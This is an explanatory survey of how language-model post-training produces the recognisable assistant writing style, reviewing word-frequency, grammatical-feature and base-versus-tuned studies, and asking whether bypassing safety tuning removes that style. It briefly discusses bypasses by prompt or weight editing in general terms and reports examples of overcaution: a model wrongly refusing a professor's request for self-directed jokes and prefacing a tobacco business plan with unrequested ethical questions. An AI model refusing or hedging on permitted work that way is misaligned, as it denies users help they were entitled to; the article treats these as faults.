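# The writing style that post-training gives language models, and what happens to it when safety tuning is bypassed

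## How a language model is trained, and where its style can come from

A large language model is a program that generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. ChatGPT, Claude and similar products run on language models that their developers have trained further to act as assistants. Many readers now recognise these assistants' style, with its stock words, hedges, bulleted lists, encouraging first line and closing offer of more help. A marker, or informally an "LLMism", is a countable feature that appears more often in assistants' text than in people's.

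The training that makes a language model an assistant also teaches it to refuse some requests and to attach warnings to its answers to others. The model therefore learns its style and its refusals at about the same time, from overlapping data, and whether they are one learned behavior or two is an open question. The answer depends partly on how the training works, because each stage can introduce habits of wording in a different way.

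### Pretraining and the base model

Training starts with pretraining. Developers gather a very large body of text and adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that it assigns a high probability to each token given the tokens before it. For a text made of tokens x₁, x₂ and so on, training minimises

loss = − Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where the sum runs over every token. A misspelt word in a forum post counts for as much as a word in a statute. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, document a family of models whose training data and intermediate versions are all public, and their pretraining ran to as many as 5.9 trillion tokens. A model that has had only this training is a base model.

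The formula doesn't favour any particular style of writing. The loss is lowest when the model matches the register of the preceding text, which is the variety of language that suits a situation, such as a news report or a chat. So a base model given part of a recipe or a quarrel writes more of the same, and it can also follow a question with more questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that a base model asked for the capital of France might go on to ask for the capitals of Germany and Italy.

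Lambert also prompted Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large base model from Meta, with the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model continued with George W. Bush's name, then moved on to the governor of Florida, an executive order, an internet gambling law and an encyclopaedia-style note on the calendar of 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, treated the same words as a question and answered in two sentences, giving Bush's name and the dates of his two terms.

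Base models have no fixed style, and *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) points out that they are also indiscriminate in content, reproducing the patterns of their data, including misinformation and abuse. According to *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), a base model can continue the speech of many characters, and later training teaches it to play one in particular.

In practice, base models see more assistant-like text than this account suggests. Ettinger and colleagues followed pretraining with a "midtraining" stage of 100 billion tokens, in which they deliberately included instructions with replies and worked reasoning to prepare the model for later training. The *PLaMo 2 Technical Report* (2025) describes using the chat format's separator token during pretraining, on data that included questions and answers. A recent base model's output may therefore resemble an assistant's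 reply because developers added assistant-like data before assistant training officially began.

### Post-training, stage by stage

Post-training is everything done after pretraining to turn a base model into an assistant. The result is a tuned model, which many papers call "instruction-tuned" or "aligned". In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) describe post-training as optimisation toward a much narrower distribution of text than the web, because developers select its data for replies that are helpful, polished, structured and pleasing to raters.

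The first stage is usually supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example replies. The loss is the one above, but summed over only the tokens of the reply. *Position* (2025), a paper on how to evaluate base models, explains that developers mask out the user's part, so the model learns to write answers but not questions. The examples used to come mainly from people. InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model and the template for much later work, used about 10,000 of them, by Lambert's account. Tülu 3, from 2024, used about a million, most of them synthetic, from models such as GPT-4o. Because the model imitates the examples token by token, it picks up whatever vocabulary and layout recur in them. Where another assistant wrote the examples, the model is trained to imitate that assistant's mannerisms too.

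Training changes a model's style quickly. In an exercise by Lambert, the reader trains a small base model on human-written replies and prints its output as training proceeds. At first the model rambles and repeats the prompt. After a few hundred steps, it gives concise answers and then stops.

The next stage is preference tuning, in which people, or models standing in for them, compare two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices and gives any reply a single score. Developers then adjust the assistant to make high-scoring replies more likely. A popular alternative, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the assistant directly on the pairs, without a reward model. Because raters choose between whole replies, preference tuning can reinforce any trait that tends to accompany their choices, most famously length,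 along with the qualities they meant to reward.

Lambert says this stage is largely about style, and reports that it made Tülu 3 substantially chattier. But it can also push style in other directions. Ettinger and colleagues adjusted the lengths of the replies in their preference data to encourage brevity in Olmo 3 Instruct, the version meant for ordinary chat. Developers can select against a habit they dislike if they have noticed it.

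The newest stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, replaces the learned judge with a program, such as a unit test or an exact-match check (Verma, 2026, *What Broke & Why*). The model tries a mathematics or coding problem many times, and training strengthens whatever led to a correct result. The program does not grade prose, and Ettinger and colleagues report that Olmo 3 Instruct kept its brevity through this stage. But the training can still affect how a model writes, because some habits of exposition help it reach the right answer. OpenAI once instructed its models, in published guidelines, to show their working before answering hard calculations. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), its models now learn to do this through reinforcement learning.

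The order given here is the textbook one, and developers do not always follow it. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, went through reinforcement learning on checkable problems, then another round of supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning that combined checkable problems with reward models for general preferences. Some developers in 2026 train several specialist models and distil them into one; Lambert counts nine specialists for Kimi K3. He adds that the makers of the most complex models do not publish their full recipes. Researchers who want to trace a mannerism to the training stage that caused it must therefore rely mostly on open models.

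An early paper, LIMA, proposed the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which holds that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and ability in pretraining, and that alignment only teaches it which format to use with users. Lambert thinks this was wrong as a general account, because reinforcement learning has since produced long chains of reasoning and large gains on hard problems, and it takes a growing share of computing power (R1's took about 5 per cent of the total). Yet he grants the narrower point that a few thousand examples can change a model's behaviour substantially. This suggests that an assistant's style may be easy to remove as well as to add.

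### Safety tuning

Safety tuning is the part of post-training that teaches a model to refuse, redirect or caution. It uses the same training methods as the rest of post-training. Developers can include refusals in the example replies for supervised fine-tuning, and they can favour harmless replies in the comparisons for preference tuning. *Apertus* (2025) describes something close to the second method, used to train an open multilingual model of the same name. A single preference stage optimised the model for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty together. The training signal came partly from existing reward models and partly from a written charter of values.

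The main reason to suspect that style and safety are entangled is that training may well shape them together if one set of scores covers both the tone of an answer and the tact of a refusal. OpenAI's 2026 account gives some reason for doubt, since it lists safety boundaries and personality among aspects of behaviour that "often require different techniques and have different failure modes". But the account describes how one company trains its models, and behaviours trained separately could still be stored in the same weights.

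### The chat template

Post-training formats all its data with a fixed markup called the chat template. The template assigns each piece of text a role: "system" for the developer's standing instructions, "user" for the person's messages and "assistant" for the model's replies. Special tokens mark where each turn begins and ends. When someone sends a message, the software wraps it in this markup and then adds the token that opens the assistant's turn. The model continues the whole conversation as a single text, generating tokens until it produces the one that closes the turn.

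A base model normally receives plain text without this structured format, whereas tuned models work better with it, as the *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) observes. The opening marker can then be a very strong cue to register, because assistant prose always followed it in post-training and is therefore the likely continuation.

Role markup can affect a reply even when the words stay the same. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) placed an identical false statement, such as "5 × 16 = 96", under different role tags, kept the rest of the text constant, and found that the tag influenced whether models explicitly flagged the error. Tags differ considerably between model families, so an effect that appears across families is less likely to come from one developer's format. A researcher studying style who gives the tuned model its template and the base model plain text changes both the weights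 and the prompt format, so either could explain a difference in style.

### Style, refusal wording and the decision to refuse

The table shows invented continuations of the prompt "How do I get into a locked garden shed?", not actual model outputs.

| Model | Invented continuation |
|---|---|
| Base model | "Lost the key and the mower's in there. Dad says leave it till Sunday but the grass is up to my knees." |
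| Tuned model, answering | "Getting locked out is frustrating! Here are a few options: look for a spare key, ask whoever fitted the lock, or call a locksmith. Would you like tips on choosing a new lock?" |
| Tuned model, refusing | "I'm sorry, but I can't help with getting into locked buildings. If the shed is yours, a locksmith can assist. Would you like tips on finding one?" |

The base model treated the question as the start of a forum post. Of the two tuned replies, one gives the requested help and the other refuses, but both have much the same voice, down to the closing offer. That shared voice is general assistant style. Refusal wording is the set of phrases tied to declining and cautioning, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with". The decision to refuse is separate from both, and concerns whether the reply contains the requested help, however it is phrased.

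Whether a model refuses a request is separate from how it words its reply, though people often confuse the two. Examples in the Model Spec, the document in which OpenAI (2025) sets out how its models should behave, show the difference. The model answers refuse both a request to help multiply a dangerous pathogen and a request to build a bomb, but the first is a single curt apology, while the second also offers to discuss harmless engineering. Cautious wording can also appear without a refusal, as in a reply that disclaims any endorsement of an extremist group but still supplies the recruitment pamphlet, which OpenAI classes as a violation. In another example, the model wrongly refuses a professor's request for jokes at his own expense, saying "Sorry, I can't assist with that."

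A model can also add cautions to acceptable help. OpenAI's 2026 account gives the example of a user who wants a business plan for a tobacco company, and it counts a reply that begins with ethical questions as a fault.

The three are therefore meant to vary independently. OpenAI lets users change the default tone and style but not its hard safety rules. A developer can instruct an assistant to talk like a pirate (Lambert's example), and it should still refuse the same requests as before, but in pirate speech.

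The distinction also affects how to interpret measurements. A researcher who measures refusals by counting disclaimers and other cautious phrases will count the pamphlet with a disclaimer as a refusal. And if a model apologizes less after it stops refusing, the drop may come only from the missing refusals, and the rest of the assistant's style may be unchanged.

### Two kinds of bypass

A bypass is any condition in which a tuned model complies where its safety tuning should have stopped it. Some bypasses change only the input and leave the weights as they were. The effects of training on the model's style remain, so any change in the writing has to come from the prompt. A prompt can easily change the style, because tuned models still respond to context. For example, an input that sets up a fictional narrator may draw out a narrator's prose, whether or not the request is harmful. A fair test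 would compare the output with what the same model writes for a harmless request in the same setting.

Other bypasses change the model's weights, through further training or direct editing, and so require access to the weights. If the new training text consists of blunt, unformatted replies, the model may become blunt for that reason alone. The proper comparison is therefore with a model trained on equally blunt replies about harmless subjects.

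If post-training adds style and safety to the base model as a single change, a model that has lost its refusals should also lose the assistant's style and go back to writing in whatever register its prompt sets. If the two are separable, some models will comply with any request while still writing like an assistant, and others will refuse without writing like one. Earlier work had tied refusal to a single direction in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Anand and colleagues ask whether the assistant's style has such a direction too.

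Bypassing safety tuning could also remove only part of the style. Refusal wording, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't", is the part most likely to disappear, since it serves little purpose in a model that never refuses. The lists and closing offers might remain.

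## Which markers recur in the text of deployed assistants

Most of the evidence about assistants' style comes from comparing how often markers appear in text that an assistant wrote, or probably helped to write, with how often they appear in text by people. These markers range from single words to the way a reply ends. The examples below are invented.

| Level | Marker | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Words | Stock vocabulary | "delve", "crucial", "underscores" |
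| Sentence patterns | "Not X but Y" | "This is not just a budget but a plan." |
| Sentence patterns | Groups of three | "clear, practical and effective" |
| Punctuation | Em dashes | "One thing matters — timing." |
| Formatting | Headers, bullets, bold text | A list in which each item opens with a bold phrase |
| Stance | Hedging | "It may be worth considering a second opinion." |
| Stance | Praise | "Great question!" |
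| Stance | Closing offers | "Would you like a checklist?" |
| Refusal wording | Apologies and disclaimers | "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." |

### How to count a marker

The simplest measure of how often a marker recurs is its rate per 1,000 words. If an assistant uses "crucial" 6 times in 4,000 words, its rate is 1.5. If people use the word 0.3 times per 1,000 words in the same kind of text, the assistant's ratio to the human baseline is 1.5 / 0.3 = 5. A ratio above 1 means overuse, and one below 1 means underuse.

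Researchers who study published papers usually measure the share that contain a word at least once. Thelwall and Kousha (2026), in *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?*, did this for 80 suspect terms in 1.25 million articles from the publisher MDPI. "Underscores" appeared in 0.8 per cent of articles in 2021, before ChatGPT, and in 22.8 per cent in 2025, a ratio of about 29 and a difference of 22 percentage points. "Enhance" rose from 28.1 to 65.3 per cent, a ratio of only 2.3 but a difference of 37 points. Ranking words by ratio therefore favours rare words over common ones, and ranking by difference does the opposite. Most of the words people joke about, such as "delve", have high ratios, but ordinary words have spread to many more articles.

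Neither number is useful unless both sets of text belong to the same register. Academic prose has many nominalisations, which are nouns made from verbs or adjectives ("implementation", "accuracy"), while conversation has few. Suppose that people and assistants both use 40 per 1,000 words in academic prose and 10 in conversation. Comparing assistants' academic prose with people's conversation would give a ratio of 4, wrongly suggesting that nominalisations are a marker of assistant text.

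The human text used as a baseline also has to predate the widespread use of AI assistants. Axios' *AI is changing how we write and speak* (2026) describes a University of Southern California study that found the diversity of writing styles in scientific journals, local news and social media fell sharply after ChatGPT's release. A baseline from 2025 would contain some of the habits the researcher wants to measure, which would make the assistant's writing look more human than it is.

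### Words

*Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2025) examines single words in 15.1 million abstracts from PubMed, an index of biomedical papers, rather than in text generated for the study. The researchers adapted a method that epidemiologists use to estimate a pandemic's toll, which compares actual deaths with the number expected without the pandemic. For each of 26,657 words, they projected a 2024 frequency from the trend in 2021 and 2022 and compared it with the actual frequency.

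"Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected, "underscores" in 13.8 times as many and "showcasing" in 10.7 times as many. Among common words, "potential" exceeded its expected frequency by the most, 5.2 percentage points, followed by "findings" and "crucial". In total, 454 words passed the threshold for excess use in 2024.

New words enter science every year, so the same analysis was run on earlier years for comparison. The next largest jump came during the COVID pandemic, with 190 excess words in 2021, almost all of them about subject matter, such as "respiratory" and "remdesivir". In 2024, 379 of the excess words were stylistic, such as "showcasing", and a new research topic is unlikely to explain their rise. Two thirds of these style words were verbs.

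These ratios still understate how much assistants overuse the words, because many of the abstracts had no help from one. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, treat the literature as a mixture. Let β be the share of papers that an assistant helped to write, h the share of purely human papers that contain some word, and a the share of assisted papers that contain it. The share in the whole literature is then

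f = (1 − β)h + βa

Since a cannot exceed 1, β must be at least (f − h) / (1 − h). For "these" in abstracts from December 2025, f was 0.50 and the expected h was 0.33, so an assistant must have helped with at least 0.17 / 0.67, or 25 per cent, of the abstracts. Combining many marker words gives a tighter estimate. Holzwarth and colleagues estimated that assistants helped with 31 per cent of abstracts in 2024 and 89 per cent of full papers by December 2025.

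The same equation, with f/h = 28 for "delves" and β = 0.31, gives an a/h of about 88. This suggests that an abstract was nearly 90 times as likely to contain "delves" if an assistant had worked on it, though the figure is rough because it combines two different collections of abstracts.

All of this assumes that the extra words come from assistants and not from people who have picked up their vocabulary. Yakura and colleagues, whose work Scientific American describes, looked for such borrowing in speech. They had ChatGPT polish millions of pages of human text, noted which words it kept adding, and tracked those words in more than 360,000 YouTube videos and 771,000 podcast episodes. Holzwarth and colleagues accept that there is some evidence of borrowing but expect its effect to be smaller and slower than that of direct editing.

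*How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025) reports that marker words now tend to occur in the same papers. The correlation between "underscore" and "pivotal" rose from 0.03 in 2022 to 0.45 in 2024. Such clustering is more likely if assistants wrote or edited some of the papers than if the words came into fashion one by one.

### Words that rose and then fell

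Lists of marker words become outdated quickly. Thelwall and Kousha found that 30 of their 80 terms were less common in 2025 than in 2024, while others kept becoming more common. The table gives the percentage of articles that contain each word.

| Word | 2021 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| delve | 0.5 | 4.9 | 2.1 |
| meticulously | 0.3 | 5.0 | 3.1 |
| intricate | 1.7 | 13.5 | 10.7 |
| underscores | 0.8 | 15.6 | 22.8 |
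| robust | 16.7 | 28.6 | 41.8 |
| enhance | 28.1 | 52.1 | 65.3 |

Some of the decline may have come from authors deleting "delve" and "intricate" from their drafts out of embarrassment. *Human-LLM Coevolution* (2025) reports that both words began to fall in abstracts on arXiv, a preprint server, after March and April 2024, when researchers publicly identified them as signs of ChatGPT. But "underscores", which Kobak and colleagues also singled out, kept rising. Newer models may also have used "delve" less in the first place. Counts of published papers can't separate the two explanations, because they include only the words left after the author's last edit.

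Asking assistants which words mark their prose is not much help. Thelwall and Kousha asked ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 for typical words of machine prose, and the models' suggestions included "moreover", "furthermore" and "thus". All three became less common in academic articles between 2021 and 2025. The figures for "moreover" and "furthermore" are suspiciously low, at under 4 per cent of full articles even in 2021. The count may have missed the capitalised forms that open a sentence, in which case it is weak evidence about those two words. "Thus", which does not have this problem, fell from 58.6 to 52.8 per cent.

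A detector built on a 2024 word list would therefore miss much of the AI-assisted text of 2026. Similarly, if a model seldom used "delve" before its safety tuning was bypassed, the word's absence afterward doesn't show that the bypass changed its style.

### Sentence patterns

Readers often complain about "not X but Y" and lists of three, but these are harder to count than words. Their wording varies, so software has to recognise the construction and then determine whether the contrast or the third item was needed. Linguists have more often used 67 grammatical features that Douglas Biber compiled in the 1980s to describe how registers differ. These include the passive, the past tense, contractions and several kinds of relative clause, and free software can count them.

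Rallapalli, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Stylistic Variation in Human and LLM Writing*, applied them to RAID, an existing corpus for testing detectors of AI-written text. RAID starts from 13,371 human documents in eight genres: abstracts, books, news, poetry, recipes, Reddit posts, reviews and Wikipedia articles. Eleven models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, were each given the title of every document and asked for the same kind of text. Each model wrote under up to four decoding strategies, or rules for choosing the next token. These rules selected either the most likely token or a random draw from the model's probabilities, with or without a penalty for repetition. The analysis covered 467,985 texts.

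As a group, the models overused nominalisations and clauses such as "produced by this process" in "the solution produced by this process", both of which pack information into noun phrases. The chat models overused both more than the other models did. The models also overused relative clauses, as in "the dog that bit me". They underused "though" and "although", sentences that open with "well" or "anyway", and negations such as "no answer is good enough". People rarely use these either, at about 0.2 to 1.2 times per 1,000 words.

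Contractions such as "can't" were also among the most overused features, which doesn't fit assistants' reputation for formality. This may be because the average includes models that aren't assistants. Five of the eleven were not chat models, and the oldest dates from 2019.

Another study of the same corpus illustrates the problem. *Linguistic and Embedding-Based Profiling of Texts* (Zanotto and Aroyehun, 2025) concluded that people write with simpler syntax than models do. One measure was the depth of a sentence's grammatical tree, which grows as clauses nest. People averaged 6.83. GPT-2 reached 16.59 when it always took the most likely token without a repetition penalty, a setting in which it tends to loop. But ChatGPT averaged 6.70 to 6.75 and GPT-4 about 6.55, so both assistants wrote slightly simpler sentences than people by this measure. Their sentences were shorter too, at 18 to 20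 words against 23.5 for people. Sentences within an assistant's text were also closer in meaning than those within a person's, which fits the common complaint that assistants repeat themselves.

Rallapalli and colleagues also compared the influence of genre, model and decoding. They averaged the 67 features for each combination of genre and source and plotted the results. Texts clustered by genre regardless of source, so a GPT-4 recipe was closer to a human recipe than to a GPT-4 poem. Within a genre, the model generally mattered more than the decoding strategy, although GPT-2 and a few other models were exceptions. The markers are therefore fairly small departures from a genre's usual style, which the models otherwise follow.

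RAID's models are now old. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues, 2026) tested seven newer tuned models: two each from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, differing in size or version, and Apertus 70B, which is roughly comparable to the largest Llama. The study covered five registers: spoken conversation, introductions to research papers, how-to articles, short stories and BBC news. All the human texts predate ChatGPT. Each prompt described the situation, such as who is speaking or what the article is about, without quoting the original, so the model had to infer what kind of language was suitable.

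A model can match people's average on every feature and still sound odd if it hits that average every time, so the authors compared whole distributions. Their measure, the maximum mean discrepancy, uses a similarity score k that is 1 for two texts with identical features and falls towards 0 as the features diverge:

MMD² = mean k(human, human) + mean k(model, model) − 2 × mean k(human, model)

If the two groups come from the same distribution, the three terms cancel, apart from sampling error. Two random samples of 600 human texts differed by at most about 0.0025. Every model differed from the human texts by more than that in every register, and the gap was especially large in conversation.

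In all five registers, every model used longer words than people did. With a few exceptions in the short stories, the models also used more nominalisations, more adjectives before nouns, fewer past-tense verbs and more present participle clauses, as in the invented sentence "The council approved the plan, marking a turning point for the town." Other markers depended on the register. In research papers, the models overused split infinitives and pairs such as "clear and concise". In conversation, they overused phrases such as "the manner in which".

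The Qwen models came closest to human writing in conversation, stories and news, and Apertus came closest in research papers and how-to articles. Showing a model up to three human examples brought it closer in some cases but never within the human range. Rewording the prompts, tested only for conversation, changed the models' distances from human writing but not their ranking.

The design may exaggerate the gap somewhat. In the story prompts, the experimenters began the assistant's turn with "Certainly, here is my answer:", which may make a model more likely to stay in the assistant's register. Still, earlier studies that prompted their models quite differently also found that assistants write dense, noun-heavy prose even where the situation calls for something looser.

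### Hedging, praise and closing offers

Stance is the attitude a text expresses towards its subject or reader. Rallapalli and colleagues found that all eleven models underused downtoners, small softening words such as "slightly" and "barely", even though assistants have a reputation for hedging. Assistants may instead hedge with whole phrases, such as "it's important to note that", which Biber's list of downtoners doesn't include. Nieth and colleagues found that in conversation all seven models were less "involved" than people, meaning that their language was more like a report than an exchange between speakers. In how-to articles, the models also used fewer of the features that mark open persuasion.

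The amount of praise varies a good deal between versions of a model. In early 2025, users complained that ChatGPT was calling mundane questions "amazing" or "fantastic", and OpenAI reversed some of its changes, according to Interaksyon's *Too many em dashes?*. A developer can therefore introduce a marker of stance by accident and soon remove it.

The fair baseline for closing offers, such as asking whether the reader would like a checklist, is the speech of people who are helping someone in a conversation. Shop assistants and helpline operators make such offers all day. News reports and essays rarely end with one, so comparing AI assistants with published prose would give an enormous ratio. Some of what seems peculiar to AI assistants may be the ordinary way people talk when they provide a service.

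### Refusals and disclaimers

Refusals are the most formulaic part of assistants' text. "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" recurs with small variations, though the wording of refusals and warnings has changed considerably since 2022.

The clearest numbers are for medical disclaimers. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 medical questions to successive generations of models and searched the answers for statements that the model is not qualified to give medical advice. A suggestion to see a doctor didn't count. The share of answers with such a disclaimer fell from 26.3 per cent in 2022 to 0.97 per cent in 2025. When models interpreted medical images, it fell from 19.6 per cent in 2023 to 1.05 per cent in 2025.

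Over roughly the same years, words such as "underscores" and "enhance" kept spreading in scientific papers. The comparison is loose, because the medical answers came straight from models and the papers came from authors who used unknown assistants, but it gives some reason to think that one kind of cautious wording can nearly vanish while the rest of the assistant's style remains. It doesn't show that safety tuning grew weaker overall, since a model that no longer adds medical disclaimers may refuse dangerous requests as firmly as before.

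Refusals changed in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) explains that OpenAI had previously trained its models to judge the request and then either comply in full or refuse outright. This worked badly for questions with both innocent and harmful uses, as in biology or computer security. OpenAI now trains models based on the safety of the reply rather than the request, and rewards them for being as helpful as they can within the safety rules. The model may respond to a borderline question by explaining the general principle, leaving out the dangerous detail and suggesting a safer route.

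This makes refusals harder to count. A search for "I'm sorry, but I can't" will find the old kind but miss a friendly bulleted list in which the model withholds the crucial step. It also brings refusals closer to the assistant's ordinary style, so a researcher can't infer from that style whether the model gave the user everything they asked for.

### Formatting and the identity of the model

Each model also has habits of its own. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, gave the same prompts to five chat models of late 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They trained a classifier on 10,000 replies from each and tested it on 1,000 more. The classifier identified the right model 97.1 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

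To find out what the classifier relied on, the authors took the replies apart:

| What the classifier received | Accuracy (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Full reply | 97.1 |
| Words only, without punctuation or formatting | 95.1 |
| Words only, in random order | 88.9 |
| Formatting only, with the text replaced by "xxx" | 73.1 |
| A one-paragraph summary by another model | 58.1 |
| Letters in random order | 39.1 |

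Assistants are easiest to tell apart by their vocabulary. Punctuation adds little information beyond the words themselves, even though Prospect (2025) calls the em dash a byword for bland AI text. Formatting, however, is surprisingly distinctive. ChatGPT often bolded the key point of each list item and added headers, while Claude wrote many replies with neither. The same test did not do much better than chance on base models, probably because they mostly write plain text.

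Assistants also differ in how they begin a response. The first token alone was enough to identify the assistant with about 50 per cent accuracy. ChatGPT often began with "certainly", while Claude tended to refer back to the prompt with "according to the text" or "based on the text". A linguist writing in Scientific American noticed that in texts about diabetes, ChatGPT wrote "blood glucose levels" where Gemini wrote "high blood sugar". Claude also used "the", "and" and "of" much less than the other four assistants.

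Instructions only partly hide these habits. When Sun and colleagues asked four smaller tuned models to write in plain text without lists or bold type, a classifier's accuracy at telling the models apart fell only from 96.3 to 91.4 per cent. Changing the decoding strategy made almost no difference to a model's style, which is consistent with the RAID results.

All of Sun's models are at least a generation old. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) reports lower accuracy on newer text, at 80.4 per cent for identifying the model's family and 49.6 per cent for identifying the individual model. The study used a simpler classifier and prompts that left the topic open, so the lower figures don't show that models have grown more alike. The results fit the finding of Nieth and colleagues that models from one family resemble each other even when they differ greatly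 in size.

The same methods also show similarities between different developers' models. Sun and colleagues left one model out of the classifier's training data, then had the classifier match that model's replies to the most similar of the other models. It assigned 82.8 per cent of Grok's replies to ChatGPT, and most often chose ChatGPT for Claude and Gemini too. Prospect lists "delve", "crucial" and "unlock" as favourites of chatbots from five companies.

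This resemblance may have several causes. The companies pretrain on much of the same web text, and their raters may reward the same qualities. They may also have trained their models on one another's output, directly or through text that people copied to the web. Sun and colleagues showed that training on the same output would be enough to produce the resemblance. After they fine-tuned two different base models on the same ChatGPT dialogues, the classifier told the two apart with 59.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 96.5 per cent without the shared training and 50 per cent for guessing.

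But that experiment shows only what can happen, which may not be what happened to Grok or Gemini. Word counts from a deployed assistant's replies reflect the combined effect of pretraining, supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and any hidden instructions the company adds. A high count of "crucial" could therefore come from web text or from raters who rewarded the word.

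## Base and tuned versions of the same model compared

Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and OLMo have all been released as both base models and tuned models made from them. The two versions share the same pretraining, so a style marker that appears only in the tuned version probably comes from post-training. OpenAI and Anthropic don't release the base versions of the models behind ChatGPT and Claude, so outsiders can't make this comparison for those models.

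In the standard experiment, a researcher splits a human-written text in two, has the base and tuned models each continue the first part, and compares their continuations with the original second part. All three continuations therefore share a topic and a starting register. Suppose, as an invented example, that a construction appears 2 times per 1,000 words in the human text, 2.2 times in the base model's and 6 times in the tuned model's. Pretraining would then have reproduced the human rate to within 10 per cent, and something after pretraining would have nearly tripled it.

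### Grammar and vocabulary

Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, ran this experiment on 12,000 English texts from six genres, including academic prose, fiction, news and speech. They took two consecutive passages of about 500 words from each text and had six models from 2024 continue the first. Four were the base and tuned versions of Llama 3 in two sizes. The other two, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini, are publicly available only as tuned models. The researchers then counted 66 of Biber's grammatical and rhetorical features.

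The four tuned models used present participial clauses at 2 to 5 times the human rate. GPT-4o put two in one sentence: "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring, evading Show's heavy blows." The tuned models also used nominalisations 1.5 to 2 times as often as people did. GPT-4o used passives that name no agent, such as "the window was broken", at about half the human rate. The base Llama models were much closer to the human rates on all these features. Size made little difference, and the tuned 70-billion-parameter Llama was no more human in style than the tuned 8-billion one.

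Some differences from human writing were already present before tuning. All four Llama models, base and tuned, used fewer downtoners than people and joined clauses with words such as "and" more often. Both GPT-4o models did the reverse. A habit that the base model already has probably comes from pretraining, or from how language models generate text in general. All eleven of RAID's older models underused downtoners, unlike the GPT-4o models, so they are a poor guide to assistants as a group.

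The differences in vocabulary were larger. GPT-4o used "tapestry" at 155 times the human rate, and it turned up in 23 per cent of the model's texts, whatever the genre. Both tuned Llama models used "palpable" nearly 50 times as often as people did. The base models' overused words look like accidents. The smaller base model used "Deborah" at 52 times the human rate, mostly because a single text repeated the name 308 times.

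The tuned models also used certain obscenities less than a hundredth as often as people did. This is one of the few stylistic differences in the study that safety tuning might explain, although training for a professional tone would have the same effect.

The base models still did not write exactly like people. A simple classifier using the 66 features could distinguish base Llama text from human text with about 75 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. For the tuned models, accuracy was typically 93 to 98 per cent.

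Reinhart and colleagues analysed only the 8,290 texts that all six models had continued properly. They excluded almost a third of the sample because at least one model had refused or given a very short answer. This kept the wording of refusals from affecting the counts, but it also removed the texts most likely to trigger safety tuning. The study therefore can't show how a tuned model writes when it comes close to refusing.

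Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, asked whether such differences amount to a change of register. They used Biber's six scales, which are built from linguistic features that tend to occur together. One scale runs from "involved" language, as in conversation, to "informational" language, as in a report. They gave each model the first 500 words of a human text from a corpus of contemporary British English and compared its output with the rest of that text.

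People don't keep to exactly the same style throughout a text either. In this corpus, the second parts were noticeably more informational than the first. The researchers therefore divided a model's average shift on each scale by a measure of how much the human texts varied between their own two parts:

b = mean(human second part − model's continuation) / SE(human second part − human first part)

SE is the standard error. A model's overall distance from human style is the length of the vector formed by its six scores:

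B = √(b₁² + b₂² + … + b₆²)

The base version of Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024, came closest to human style in English. Its average shift was about as large as the difference between the two parts of a human text. Most other models moved towards informational prose, which fits the noun-heavy style that Reinhart and colleagues found. They also moved towards explicit reference, naming people, places and times instead of using words such as "there" and "then". Most models did badly on the explicit reference scale, but davinci-002, an old base model from OpenAI, did well.

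Milička and colleagues compared the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 directly. The tuned version failed badly on some texts, which received nearly identical scores on two of the scales even though the human originals varied. The result for base models covers only English, because neither Llama nor davinci-002 produced usable Czech, the other language in the study.

### Overlap with human text

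A model could also differ from people in ways that Biber's list of features doesn't cover. Anand and colleagues used two measures that don't depend on such a list. They took the openings of 100 human-written texts from each of five domains: scientific abstracts, creative fiction, opinion pieces, college essays and news articles. Almost all the texts predate ChatGPT. Base and tuned versions of the same models continued each opening, and the researchers kept only continuations within 20 per cent of the length of the human continuation.

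The first measure is how much of a continuation already exists, word for word, in a large collection of human text. For a continuation of N words, let ℓᵢ be the length of the longest run of words that starts at word i and appears somewhere in the collection. The overlap density is the average of these lengths:

ρ = (1/N) × Σ ℓᵢ

If the collection contains "the cat sat" and "sat quietly" but not "cat sat quietly", the longest matches starting at each word of the text "the cat sat quietly" are 3, 2, 2 and 1 words long. The density is the average of these lengths, 8/4 = 2. The real collection held roughly 600 billion tokens of web pages, books, papers and forum posts, nearly all from before 2023.

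| Domain | Human | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific abstracts | 12.22 | 8.82 | 6.25 |
| Creative fiction | 10.27 | 6.76 | 5.16 |
| Opinion pieces | 6.11 | 5.11 | 4.78 |
| College essays | 10.73 | 5.70 | 4.87 |
| News articles | 11.74 | 7.78 | 5.34 |

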